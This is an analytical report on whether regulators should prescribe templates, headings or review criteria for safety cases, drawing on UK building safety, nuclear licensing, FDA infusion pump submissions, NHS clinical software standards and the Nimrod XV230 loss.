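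The regulator's guidance became more detailed in December 2024, as successive versions of *Preparing a safety case report* (2024) show. Owners must now cover a long list of subjects. Many are facts that would fit on a data form, such as the building's height, number of staircases and balcony materials. Others call for reasoning, especially how each responsible person is taking all reasonable steps to manage the risks. The list is close to a set of required headings, but the owner still has to write the argument. The guidance doesn't explain why the regulator has not provided a template. Brocade's *Safety Case Report* (2026), an outline from a software company, says the regulator deliberately chose not to provide one because each report must be proportionate to its building. That fits the 2021 principles, but the explanation is the company's, not the regulator's.

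Brocade's outline is one of several products that fill the gap. It has seven sections, and the company tells users to rewrite all of them for their own building. Vantify's guide, *Preparing a Building Safety Case Report*, can also serve as a checklist. *Preparing safety case reports for Higher-Risk Buildings*, from IStructE, the professional body for structural engineers, sets out a consistent way to assess structural risks and present the evidence.

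A template in SafetyCulture's public library goes further and includes finished assurances, such as a statement that the report's authors were competent to write it. A user who has checked nobody's qualifications can leave that statement in place, so a reader learns nothing from it. The regulator wanted owners to think about each building separately, but because it published no template, other organisations wrote their own. The regulator does not control what those templates contain, and its reviewers may not recognise stock text.

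### Uneven quality and difficult comparison

Leaving the argument open favours organisations that already have expertise. In the interviews for the Health and Safety Executive, property developers and companies that build flats to rent were mostly confident that they could produce a good report, even if they had not started. Resident management companies had little money or expertise and often assumed that a consultant or managing agent would write the report for them. One report may be better than another because the building's owner could afford more help, even if the building is no safer.

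The regulator's list of contents lets a reviewer look up the same facts about two buildings, but the owners' reasoning is harder to compare. One owner might argue that sprinklers over the bins make up for a chute that opens onto the corridor. Another might enclose the chute and never mention sprinklers, and the reviewer would have to find out whether that owner had rejected or overlooked them. This difficulty matters less if the reviewer only has to decide whether one building is acceptably safe, but owners had registered more than 12,000 buildings by April 2024, and the regulator has to decide which ones need its attention first.

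Wilkinson's remedy for weak safety cases is a capable regulator, which is expensive. Wilkinson thinks offshore regulators in Britain and Australia have had somewhat better pay and higher standing than those in the United States, at least in the past. Without a template, reviewers have to know enough about the subject to notice what the company has left out. A regulator that can't recruit such people will end up accepting arguments it can't test.

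## The case for prescribing headings and review criteria only

A regulator can specify which subjects a safety case must cover and how reviewers will judge it, while leaving the reasoning to the developer. Supporters expect this approach to keep most of the comparability between safety cases that a template would provide, with less risk that companies will copy an argument they haven't thought about.

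Suppose two lift manufacturers both write a section called "Ways in which the door could injure a passenger". The regulator has announced that its reviewers will check whether the trials included the smallest and lowest object likely to be in the doorway. A reviewer can turn to the same section in both submissions and check for the same thing. If one company used a model of a toddler's hand and the other a wooden block, the difference is easy to see. The reviewer can't compare the arguments claim by claim, because each company has organised its own. But the regulator didn't supply a ready-made sentence stating that the door is safe, so each company had to write one or find one to copy.

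Published criteria can also help reviewers reach similar verdicts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists consistent judgements among the purposes of the Health and Safety Executive's manual for assessing gas companies' safety cases.

The balance between headings and criteria varies. The European railway signalling standard prescribes the headings of a safety case, UL 4600 prescribes topics for autonomous vehicle safety cases, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists what a Model Report must contain. Britain's nuclear regulator relies mainly on criteria.

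### What nuclear inspectors look for

A British nuclear site needs a licence, and the licence requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which assesses these cases, does not prescribe their format. It publishes assessment principles and more detailed guides to applying them. ONR writes both for its inspectors, but companies can read them to learn what the inspectors will expect. In June 2026 ONR replaced its guide to safety cases, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), with a streamlined one, *Safety cases* (2026), without fundamentally changing the standards.

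ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation or way of setting out the case. They have to judge whether the company has shown by logical argument from evidence that its operations are safe. An inspector should be able to trace each claim to its support. For example, calculations, experiments and operating records might support the claim that the reactor's fuel will hold in its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Important claims often need several arguments that rest on different kinds of evidence. In the 2022 guide, ONR also warned inspectors about documents that supply arguments and evidence without first establishing the main claims, because it may be too early to assess such a case.

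The 2026 guide lists nine qualities of a good safety case, with typical warning signs for each. The table gives part of the entry for five of them.

| Quality | What an inspector expects | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The case matches the plant as it is now, including past modifications | The authors don't know the plant well |
| Complete | The case covers every mode of operation, including shutdown and maintenance | The company made its decisions first and added the justification at the end |
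| Evidential | The authors identify key assumptions and how much depends on them | Expert judgement supports a claim and nobody has challenged it |
| Integrated | The case covers dependence on outside services such as power and water | All the expected parts are there, but nothing shows how they fit together |
| Balanced | The authors explain weaknesses and uncertainties openly | The authors play down difficulties or argue them away |

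Some of ONR's criteria call for thinking that is hard to fake. Under the 2022 guide, a company that says it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable should record every option it considered and justify its choice. It should reject an option only if the option is less effective than the one chosen or would cost grossly more than it is worth. With such a record, a reviewer could tell whether the owner of the flats with the rubbish chute had rejected sprinklers or overlooked them.

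ONR had also noticed that when companies call on expert judgement, it usually supports the claim. Honest experts ought to conclude sometimes that a claim does not hold without improvements to the plant, so an inspector who finds twenty expert judgements in a row favouring the company has reason to look harder at all of them.

The 2026 guide adds that a company should disclose where it has used AI to draft the safety case or compile its arguments. This could help reviewers of any safety case, because software can now produce plausible text under any heading.

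Regulators that use criteria of this kind still need expert reviewers. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) makes inspectors responsible for deciding which principles apply to a given plant. Inspectors should also give the overall balance of safety priority over rigid satisfaction of each principle. Experts can use such criteria as reminders, but a novice may not know when a particular criterion matters.

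### Prompts for objections

A company asked for weaknesses can mention a few trivial ones. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests that engineers ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", which tends to attract people who agree. It also regards a safety case that fails to show a system is safe as a success, because the people responsible need to know about that failure. It is wary of Leveson's proposal to concentrate on showing that a system is unsafe, because that might replace one bias with another.

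The Working Group thought that common definitions of a safety case encourage one-sided arguments. In 2021 it preferred ONR's definition, which required a description of the risks and the measures against them but did not seem to require the conclusion that the plant was safe. In its 2026 guide, ONR defines a safety case as an argument "to justify nuclear safety", which is closer to the definitions the group criticised. Inspectors still have to look for balance, though the document's purpose is now to reach a favourable conclusion.

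A regulator could give developers a form for recording objections without writing the objections itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) includes two forms that could serve this purpose. Adelard staff wrote it, and the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, sponsored the project. Most of the templates are argument patterns for vehicles and drones that use machine learning, but the two forms contain no claims about any product, so a regulator could attach them to any set of headings.

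In words, the template for defeaters comes to this:

Regulators could prescribe headings that cover each claim and the developer's confidence in it before and after considering objections. Under these headings, the developer would give the reasons for its initial confidence, list the reasons to doubt the claim, and justify that list by explaining who looked for doubts and how. It would respond to each doubt with a new claim, new evidence, or a reason the doubt does not apply, and then explain why the remaining doubt still allows its final level of confidence.

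Suppose the claim is that the lift's light curtain reverses the door before the door hurts anyone. A mechanic points out that the engineers ran every trial with a clean sensor. A dog owner says that a lead may be too thin to break the beam, and an engineer worries that sunlight could dazzle the sensor. The manufacturer runs new trials with a dusty sensor, adds a claim that the lift won't start moving while something is pulling on the door, and dismisses the worry about sunlight because it sells this model only for underground stations. The writer then has to explain why the remaining doubt is small enough.

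That explanation is the weakest part of the template. Bloomfield and colleagues say that combining doubts into a level of confidence is still a research topic. In many cases the writer will judge that the doubts no longer matter and call the final confidence "adequate". A writer in a hurry could list three easy doubts, dismiss them and use the same word. The best protection against this is the line about who looked for the doubts, because a reviewer can ask whether any of those people had ever repaired a lift.

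The other template deals with confidence in evidence:

> Claim: {evidence} shows that {fact}.  
> Content: {evidence} reports {fact}, so no further inference is needed.  
> Trustworthiness: {who produced the evidence, how they produced it, and how the company protected the record}.

For the door trials, the fact might be that the installed door reversed all 500 times. The claim that it will reverse for passengers goes beyond the laboratory's report, so the manufacturer must argue for it elsewhere in the safety case. The writer also has to say whether the testers were competent, whether the report covers the current version of the door's software, and whether anyone could have altered the results. Each answer depends on more evidence, which also has to be trustworthy, so the questions could continue indefinitely. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a company deal with shared matters, such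 as record-keeping, once for the whole case.

To find realistic defeaters, the team held two workshops in the summer of 2020 with defence officials and outside experts. The workshops produced 18 objections to the claim that an autonomous system's safety requirements are adequate, each with possible responses. One objection is that engineers can trace a requirement, such as detecting pedestrians, to training data and test cases but not to the parts of a neural network that meet it. They can show that the system detects the pedestrians in the tests, but not that it will detect pedestrians in general. The suggested responses are to test more and to state more precisely what the system can detect, which may mean restricting its use. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such responses may only weaken an objection or change what the developer is claiming.

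A list like this helps a developer who would not have thought of the objections. Supplying the responses as well brings back some of the risk of copying. Four of the 18 objections have the same suggested response, which is to use an agile development process that revises the requirements. A developer could paste that response into a safety case without revising any requirements. A regulator worried about copying could publish only the objections.

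Bloomfield and colleagues wanted templates that guide users without stopping them from thinking further. Early readers gave favourable feedback, but the team had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle. That feedback therefore can't show whether people who use the templates' prompts find more objections than people who don't.

### Departing from a default with reasons

A regulator can also make its headings or criteria a default. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a layout for reactor safety reports. In 2022, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, called it one possible starting point that a company would have to develop further to meet British expectations.

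The regulator has to decide how good a company's reasons for departing from what it prescribes must be. In the draft principles, ONR allows companies to submit safety cases that take a different approach and tells inspectors to consider them on their merits. Inspectors need assurance that the alternative leads to safety outcomes equivalent to following the principles. They can also advise a company that plans something very different to discuss it before doing work that ONR might not accept.

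Equivalence can be easy or hard to show. A manufacturer whose lift doors are pushed open by hand could explain in one sentence why it omitted the section on motor force. A manufacturer that replaced the light curtain with a camera and image recognition would have to show that the camera is at least as good at detecting a child's hand. Departing from a heading is still less disruptive than departing from an argument template, because with a template the company must also recheck the prewritten claims that depend on the part it changed.

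Companies may not use the freedom to depart from a template, because the default is familiar and an alternative might mean months of discussion followed by a refusal. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation, described a culture of risk aversion "irrespective of cost". A summary by the law firm CMS, *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system*, adds that the taskforce found a systemic reluctance to challenge the regulators. Yet the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on safety documents makes clear that the guidance is not mandatory, and a 2022 UK government review called ONR a strong example of principles-based regulation. Companies may treat guidance as binding even when the regulator says it is not. The taskforce reviewed the whole system, including planning and overlapping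 regulators, so its findings don't show how often a company wanted to depart from a guide and decided against it.

### Objections from both sides

Advocates of full templates say that headings give no guidance on the hardest part of a safety case, the inference from evidence to claim. Wassyng and colleagues found that industrial cases lacked this reasoning, and a company can fill in every heading without supplying it. ONR's 2022 and 2026 guides both list, among common problems, cases that have all the expected parts but no "route map" between them. Even Bloomfield and colleagues often leave the justification for an inference out of their diagrams to save space, although they say that a real safety case would need it.

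ONR's inspectors check for the missing reasoning, so a company that omits it may have to try again. But they check only after the company has written its argument, whereas an argument template would have supplied the reasoning at the start.

If this objection is right, safety cases written to prescribed headings should be complete and contain plenty of evidence, but reviewers will probably spend much of their time asking why the evidence supports the claims. Companies with experienced authors should do much better than the rest, and a template should narrow the gap. If the objection is wrong, companies that know reviewers will ask for the reasoning will probably supply it about as often as companies that use a template.

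Supporters of leaving everything to the developer say that published criteria soon become a template, because consultants write to them. A consultant who has seen ten submissions pass knows what satisfied the reviewers under each heading and can sell the same paragraphs to the next client. Companies have already treated some of ONR's criteria as pass marks. ONR sets numerical targets for radiation risk to help inspectors judge whether a company has done enough. It reported that some companies' safety cases used meeting the targets as proof that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, when the law may require companies to go further.

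This objection predicts that safety cases will become more alike after a regulator publishes its criteria, even when the products differ. Companies would rarely depart from the default, and hazards that the criteria don't mention would be missing from the safety cases and come to light in accidents. Finding the same paragraph about children's hands in the safety cases for a nursery's lift and a warehouse's lift would count against the middle position, but a shared order and vocabulary would not, since comparability depends on them. If the objection is wrong, the reasoning would differ where the products do, and some companies would raise hazards that the regulator never asked about.

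Both objections could apply to the same submission. A consultant's stock text can fill every heading without explaining why the evidence supports the claims. The submission would then be as uniform as one written from a template, but no panel of experts would have checked its argument.

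## Whether templates help reviewers: medical devices and health software

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps between 2005 and 2009. Manufacturers also had to recall pumps. The FDA responded by asking manufacturers for safety cases, and later reported what happened to the first 30 applications that included one. This is the closest thing to a trial of whether structured arguments help reviewers, although it tested safety cases in general rather than templates.

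The reported problems included software errors, confusing controls, dead batteries and alarms that failed to sound. In some reports the manufacturer gave the cause as "unknown". The FDA says later analyses traced many of these to design faults that the manufacturer could have corrected before selling the pump.

On 23 April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance asking companies to include a safety case in their 510(k). A 510(k) is the application in which a company shows that a new or modified device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The draft listed 56 potential hazards and asked companies to address those that applied to their device. One company or trade body complained that the work was hard to estimate without more specific guidance on what the FDA wanted to see.

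The first safety cases for infusion pumps went badly. The trade newsletter The Gray Sheet ran the headline *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (CDRH is the FDA's centre for medical devices). A template might have helped, but inexperience alone could explain the poor start. The FDA was also new to safety cases, so it requested them for only one type of high-risk device.

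### What the FDA wrote in advance

The FDA's final guidance of December 2014, which is not binding, does not prescribe a format for safety cases. It calls for a unique safety case for every newly developed pump, because the hazards depend on the design. It encourages companies to reuse high-level argument structures from earlier cases, provided they check that the structures fit the new pump. It also says that a company that invents its own format should add a summary to help the reviewer navigate the case.

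The FDA did write one part in advance, the hazards. Every safety case should address four general hazards: delivery errors, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shocks. Eight tables give examples of more specific hazards and their possible causes. For instance, a user may ignore a warning because the pump displays it too often, or a pet may damage the tubing. The FDA offers the tables as a starting point and expects each company to look for more hazards itself.

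The guidance is therefore closest to the prompts for objections that Bloomfield and colleagues designed for autonomous vehicles. The regulator lists possible hazards and leaves the company to write the safety argument. This makes it easier to cover a wide class of products. The same tables apply to insulin pumps, feeding pumps, pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers, and elastomeric pumps, which squeeze the drug out of a stretched balloon and need no battery. A company that makes elastomeric pumps can skip the battery hazards. An argument template for all these pumps would need an optional branch wherever a claim depended on battery power.

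The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the company's hazard analysis is complete, including the techniques it used, which lets reviewers see how the company looked for hazards. Reviewers compare the safety case with reports about pumps already in use. If a company argues that nurses will hear its alarm, but hospitals report that nurses miss a similar one, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the argument, whatever its format.

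### The pilot of 30 submissions

The pilot covered 30 applications that companies submitted between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the safety cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications. Companies took more days to answer the agency's questions, and the FDA's own review time did not change significantly. The FDA gives no figures for these effects.

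One plausible explanation is that safety cases let reviewers ask more precise questions. A company that knew exactly which claim lacked support could spend a few months on new tests instead of giving up. That would explain both the longer response times and the rise in clearances. But clearances would also rise if a well-organised argument made weak evidence look better, which would fit Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. The pilot's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because its measure of success was the decision of the same agency that had asked for the safety cases.

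The FDA was also trying to improve pumps in several other ways, any of which could have led to better applications without a safety case. In April 2010 it wrote to all manufacturers, urging them to discuss their applications early and offering to look at their software before they applied. It held a public workshop the following month, and from November 2011 it inspected all 20 registered manufacturers.

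Which companies took part, and when they applied, may also have raised the pilot's success rate. The FDA had been receiving about 31 applications a year, so at that rate around 70 would have arrived during the pilot. If they did, the pilot covered less than half of them, and the companies in it may have been the best prepared. If fewer arrived, some companies may have delayed applying until they had a stronger case.

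The most relevant result for templates is that review time stayed about the same. Supporters of templates could say they would expect this, since each company had organised its own argument. But review time would also stay about the same if reading an argument took as much time as the argument saved. To distinguish between these explanations, the FDA would have had to give some of the companies a common template and compare their review times with the rest.

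It is also unclear whether patients became safer. The FDA says its inspections of manufacturers found improvement, but when Sujan and colleagues published their review in 2016, the agency had not released any figures on pump incidents since it began asking for safety cases. Such figures would be hard to interpret. The FDA was making users more aware of pump problems, which may have led them to report more. Hospitals also keep pumps for years, so old designs continue to cause incidents long after better ones go on sale.

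### How much work a template could save

American agencies have to estimate how much paperwork they create. The FDA's estimates for pump safety cases, and industry's objections, appear in the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014). The FDA first allowed one hour for each of the 56 hazards, then doubled the total to 112 hours after a complaint. One commenter thought that even an experienced team would need 560 hours. Another had informally surveyed manufacturers, whose answers averaged 12.83 person-months and went as high as 36.

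The FDA kept its estimate at 112 hours. It argued that the industry's estimate of 560 hours included work the law already required, such as gathering data from product development. The agency had spent two years developing its own argument structures, and in its experience most of the effort went into identifying hazards correctly and finding effective ways to control them.

The disagreement matters because a template mainly saves writing time. At 160 hours a month, 12.83 person-months is about 2,050 hours. If the FDA is right and the report takes only 112 of those hours, a template that eliminated all of that work would save about 5% of the total. A template would save much more if companies spend most of their time working out how to structure the argument. The commenter who ran the survey had created a report template for pumps, but according to the notice, the hours would probably be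 significant even with a template like it.

### A generic safety case offered for reuse

Before the FDA issued its draft, Weinstock and Goodenough (2009) showed what a reusable argument for infusion pumps might look like in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*. They were at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and had help from FDA staff, a pump manufacturer and a children's hospital. They used a fictional pump so that they could publish the safety case without revealing any company's secrets. They completed only part of the case, developing the claims about programming the pump in some detail but leaving others, such as those about malfunctions, for later.

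In one of their examples, the claim is that a pump running on its battery sounds and displays an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Both numbers are blanks that a company can change. To support the claim, a company would test old and new batteries under different electrical loads and show that the pump estimates the remaining charge accurately.

A pump could pass all these tests and still be dangerous. A busy nurse may need more than ten minutes to respond, or nobody may be close enough to hear the alarm. Weinstock and Goodenough therefore put the claim inside a larger argument about the hazard of a patient no longer receiving a drug. If a regulator published only the ten-minute acceptance criterion, reviewers could not tell whether it suited a particular ward.

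They also turned existing FDA advice into an argument pattern. The advice listed ways in which a trial of a pump's controls can give misleadingly good results. In words, the pattern is roughly this:

> Claim: people can operate {pump} without making dangerous mistakes.  
> Evidence: {user trials with a low error rate}.  
> Claim: the manufacturer's sponsorship did not affect how participants behaved.  
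> Claim: participants had the abilities, motivation and knowledge of typical users.  
> Claim: the people collecting the data did not help participants.  
> Claim: participants' training was no more recent or thorough than real users' training would be.

A company that trained its participants on the morning of the trial can't truthfully make the last claim. A company might read the same point as a warning in ordinary guidance and forget it, but if it ignored the point in a template, its argument would have a visible gap.

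Weinstock and Goodenough expected patterns like this to make reviews faster. Once reviewers had accepted a pattern, they could check that the next company had filled it in properly, that the pattern's assumptions still held, and that the evidence was good, without studying the whole argument again. But if the first reviewers miss a mistake in the pattern, later ones are unlikely to find it, because they no longer examine that part.

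The generic case also contains claims that a manufacturer can't support alone. For example, the claim that nurses enter the prescribed dose relies on hospital procedures for checking the dose, staff training records, and a log of past errors. A company applying to sell a new pump has none of these. A template for manufacturers would have to treat such claims as assumptions, and someone at each hospital would have to check them.

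### A form without an argument

Weinstock and Goodenough wanted the FDA to help publish a set of model arguments for different devices. They also quote someone at the agency who feared that optional safety cases would create a "digital divide", because reviewers would have to treat companies fairly whether or not they submitted one.

The FDA later standardised applications in a different way. Since October 2023, it has required companies to submit nearly all 510(k)s through eSTAR, an interactive PDF form. Companies provide the device's description, intended use, comparison with an existing device and test reports in a fixed order, and the form flags anything missing. For this comparison, eSTAR is a data form with places for attachments.

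A reviewer can use eSTAR to quickly find the battery tests for two pumps. But eSTAR, like any data form, won't show why a 10-minute warning is long enough for one of them. This limits what regulators can learn from eSTAR about argument templates. Even if it makes reviews much faster, reviewers would save that time by finding documents more easily and receiving fewer incomplete applications.

### England's templates for health software

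Sujan and colleagues compared safety cases in six industries, including nuclear power and civil aviation, to see what healthcare could learn from them. Specialists reviewed the literature on each industry over about three months in 2011, and the findings were then checked at a workshop. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, not because anyone had shown that they worked. Many sectors had poorly defined acceptance criteria, which made it harder for overstretched regulators to build expertise. Researchers had also paid more attention to how companies write safety cases than to how regulators should review them.

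They concluded that hospitals might do better to use a safety case to describe their current risks than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. Healthcare has no agreed level of acceptable risk, and a hospital that fears punishment may not be candid. A template for that purpose would have spaces for risks and uncertainties but no prewritten conclusion that the system is safe.

England already required safety cases for health software, such as electronic patient records and programs that help doctors make decisions. Two standards apply, both dating from 2009 and last revised in 2018. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. Hospitals need their own safety case because software that is safe in one ward may be dangerous in another where staff have less training or an older system supplies the data.

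Both standards require a hazard log, which NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes as a record of each hazard, its possible effect on patients, the controls and the remaining risk. The safety case report presents the argument that the software is safe to use. A clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with training in risk management, oversees the work.

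The National Health Service (NHS) publishes optional templates for these documents. On the page *Clinical Safety documentation*, last edited in October 2024, it invites organisations to "use and rebrand" them. The page also includes an optional list of hazards for online and video consultations, which the NHS warns is not definitive.

Even a simple template can produce entries that look comparable but mean different things. The NHS hazard log has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls". *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), published by Safehand, a company that runs more than 25 training courses a year, reports that people interpret these headings in many different ways. Suppose two programs could each show a doctor the wrong patient's allergies, and both display the patient's name at the top of the screen. One manufacturer might rate the initial risk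 as if there were no controls, while the other might count the displayed name as a control and give a lower rating. A reviewer who compared the ratings would think the second program was safer, although the manufacturers had only interpreted the heading differently.

An NHS Scotland template for safety case reports consists mainly of headings with instructions beneath them. For example, the author has to summarise the quality checks and give the dates of any sessions where staff raised problems. It also supplies some standard wording for the conclusion.

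Software suppliers sometimes write the conclusion into the template. Concentric Health sells a program that patients use to give consent for treatment. Its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* leaves the hospital's name blank but states that every hazard is low or medium risk and that "no further mitigation is required at this time". One of the hazards is that the consent forms for a day's operations are stored in different places. The risk depends on how each hospital keeps its records, which the supplier can't know when writing the template.

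The supplier knows its own software, and the template includes a section for the precautions that each hospital has to take. A safety officer could use the template to save time and then examine local risks properly, but could also just insert the hospital's name and have a finished report within minutes.

### Missing safety cases in English hospitals

In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to find out how many organisations were following the two standards (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). They wrote to 239 NHS organisations, and 204 replied. The organisations that could give a number reported 14,747 uses of digital technology in total. A program used by 40 hospitals counts 40 times, because each hospital needs its own safety case.

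About 70% of the technologies had no documented safety case from either the manufacturer or the hospital, and 17% had one from each. These percentages exclude organisations that could not answer the questions about compliance, and the 70% figure is based on 143 organisations with 8,536 technologies. In the typical hospital trust, about a quarter of the technologies met both standards.

The true proportion is uncertain because organisations differed in what they counted. Some trusts reported only three technologies, while one reported 1,115. One organisation counted only its five main patient record systems. A missing report doesn't show that the software is dangerous, and some hospitals may have done the work but lost the documents. Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services, so they could benefit if hospitals did more of this work. Still, the shortfall is so large that such errors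 are unlikely to account for most of it.

Hospitals could already download templates, so the lack of a suitable form doesn't seem to be the main reason safety cases are missing. In the replies that Oskrochi and colleagues quote, organisations say that they did not ask suppliers for safety cases, that they thought the rules covered only certain systems, or that they reviewed old software only after a serious incident or when it changed. None of them complains about the format of the report, and a better template wouldn't help a hospital that never tried to write a safety case.

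No central body checks whether organisations follow the standards, and a hospital can buy and use software without anyone outside the hospital asking for the safety case. Although the standards are described as mandatory, organisations must currently only "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. New laws will allow future versions to require compliance from software suppliers as well as hospitals.

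A follow-up published in August 2026 examined the written replies more closely, along with figures on clinical safety officers. According to the BMJ Group, the researchers identified four causes of poor compliance: people did not understand the standards, management was weak, checks were ineffective, and hospitals treated the safety officer's job as an extra duty. The researchers want a regulator to enforce the standards and hospitals to make the safety officer a professional post. The follow-up's totals are slightly higher than the original study's, at 211 replies and 14,848 technologies, but the overall percentages are the same.

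NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. Oskrochi and colleagues had found an average of 107 technologies per trust, or about 80 for each full-time officer. If an officer works 220 days a year, that allows less than three days a year for each technology, including updates and incidents. The real figure is probably lower, since many officers do the work alongside other duties. A template that saved a day on each report would help them considerably, but it might also encourage them to skip the longest part of the work, finding out how ward staff actually use the software.

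Stronger enforcement would probably produce more safety cases, though thirteen organisations reported that all their technologies met both standards without it. Eight of these were regional planning boards, which generally use few technologies, but one was a trust with 50. Enforcement could have little effect on safety if inspectors only check that a report exists. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reports they counted, so a hospital that completed Concentric Health's report without investigating anything would have improved its score in their survey. They also mention "boiler plate" safety cases in which someone has barely changed a template.

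One part of the NHS does ask to see the documents. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers that want to offer certain products through a national catalogue to submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log for full assessment. These suppliers work to the same standard, DCB0129, as those that sell directly to hospitals. If their safety cases turned out to be much better, the difference would have more to do with being assessed than with the form, although suppliers that choose to enter the catalogue may be more capable to begin with.

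NHS England is revising both standards. It held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025, and participants wanted more detailed requirements for high-risk software but more freedom elsewhere. They also thought current ways of ensuring compliance were inadequate. In the public consultation that closed in September 2026, NHS England asked what would help organisations comply and included "standardised templates and tools" among the options. Respondents who chose that option could have wanted either a better hazard log or a prewritten argument.

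NHS England says it may be able to issue revised templates quickly, while other changes will take longer. If the templates arrive before any stronger enforcement, researchers could repeat the freedom-of-information survey in between to see how much difference the templates alone make. They would need to read a sample of the safety cases as well as count them, because a template that only made them quicker to produce would also raise the total.

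## Whether templates replace thinking: defence and the experiments

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, listed a fire hazard involving the pipe that set the fuel alight, but nobody had assessed the hazard properly. The accident is a useful test of whether standard formats stop people thinking, because the official inquiry criticised the format of military safety cases as well as the people who wrote this one.

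### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner, had just refuelled in mid-air. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the first fire warning came 11 minutes after refuelling and the last radio contact five minutes later. Fuel had probably overflowed from a tank, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into an enclosed bay, where it touched a pipe carrying very hot air.

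The danger had built up over two decades. The manufacturers fitted the hot-air pipe in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, there was at least a 50% chance that no part of the aircraft failed, so checking each part against its specification might have revealed nothing. To find the danger, someone had to ask what would happen if fuel from one system reached the heat of another.

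The Ministry of Defence paid BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, to carry out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's findings quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

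The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". An open hazard still needed work, and an unclassified one had no risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard involving the hot-air pipe. For many of the open hazards, the only recommendation was a vague call for further work.

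At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work although its representatives had not read any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not.

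The day after the Haddon-Cave report came out, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

The safety case also contained factual errors. The table lists four that the Military Aviation Authority describes and, for each, the people who were probably best placed to correct it.

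| In the safety case | On the aircraft | Who probably knew |
|---|---|---|
| A system in the bay detects and puts out fires | The bay had no such system | Maintenance engineers |
| The hot-air pipe is in use only when the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Aircrew |
| Insulation keeps the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the pipework had none | Maintenance engineers |
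| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Anyone with the repair records |

Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The only computer with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

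### How much the format was to blame

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings common to military safety cases. One was that companies wrote them only to comply with the rules, in the "same, repetitive, mechanical format". He called this a secretarial exercise and reported that secretaries at consultancies had prepared some of the safety cases. Of his findings, this one most directly supports opponents of templates. Several others had little to do with format, such as routine outsourcing, ignoring the effects of age, and auditors checking how a safety case was produced but not whether it was right.

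Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", and he set out six principles for writing them. The cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". By home-grown he meant that the armed forces and their regulator should write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

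A template can satisfy most of these principles. A short, plainly worded one might even make a safety case more succinct and easier to understand. An argument template conflicts with the "home-grown" principle, but required headings would not.

Haddon-Cave also agreed with two University of York researchers that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and show where more work is needed, without claiming that the system is safe. A regulator could word a template's top claim this way, for example as "the risks of {aircraft} are under control, except for {hazards still needing action}". A team that had not finished its work could then still submit an honest document.

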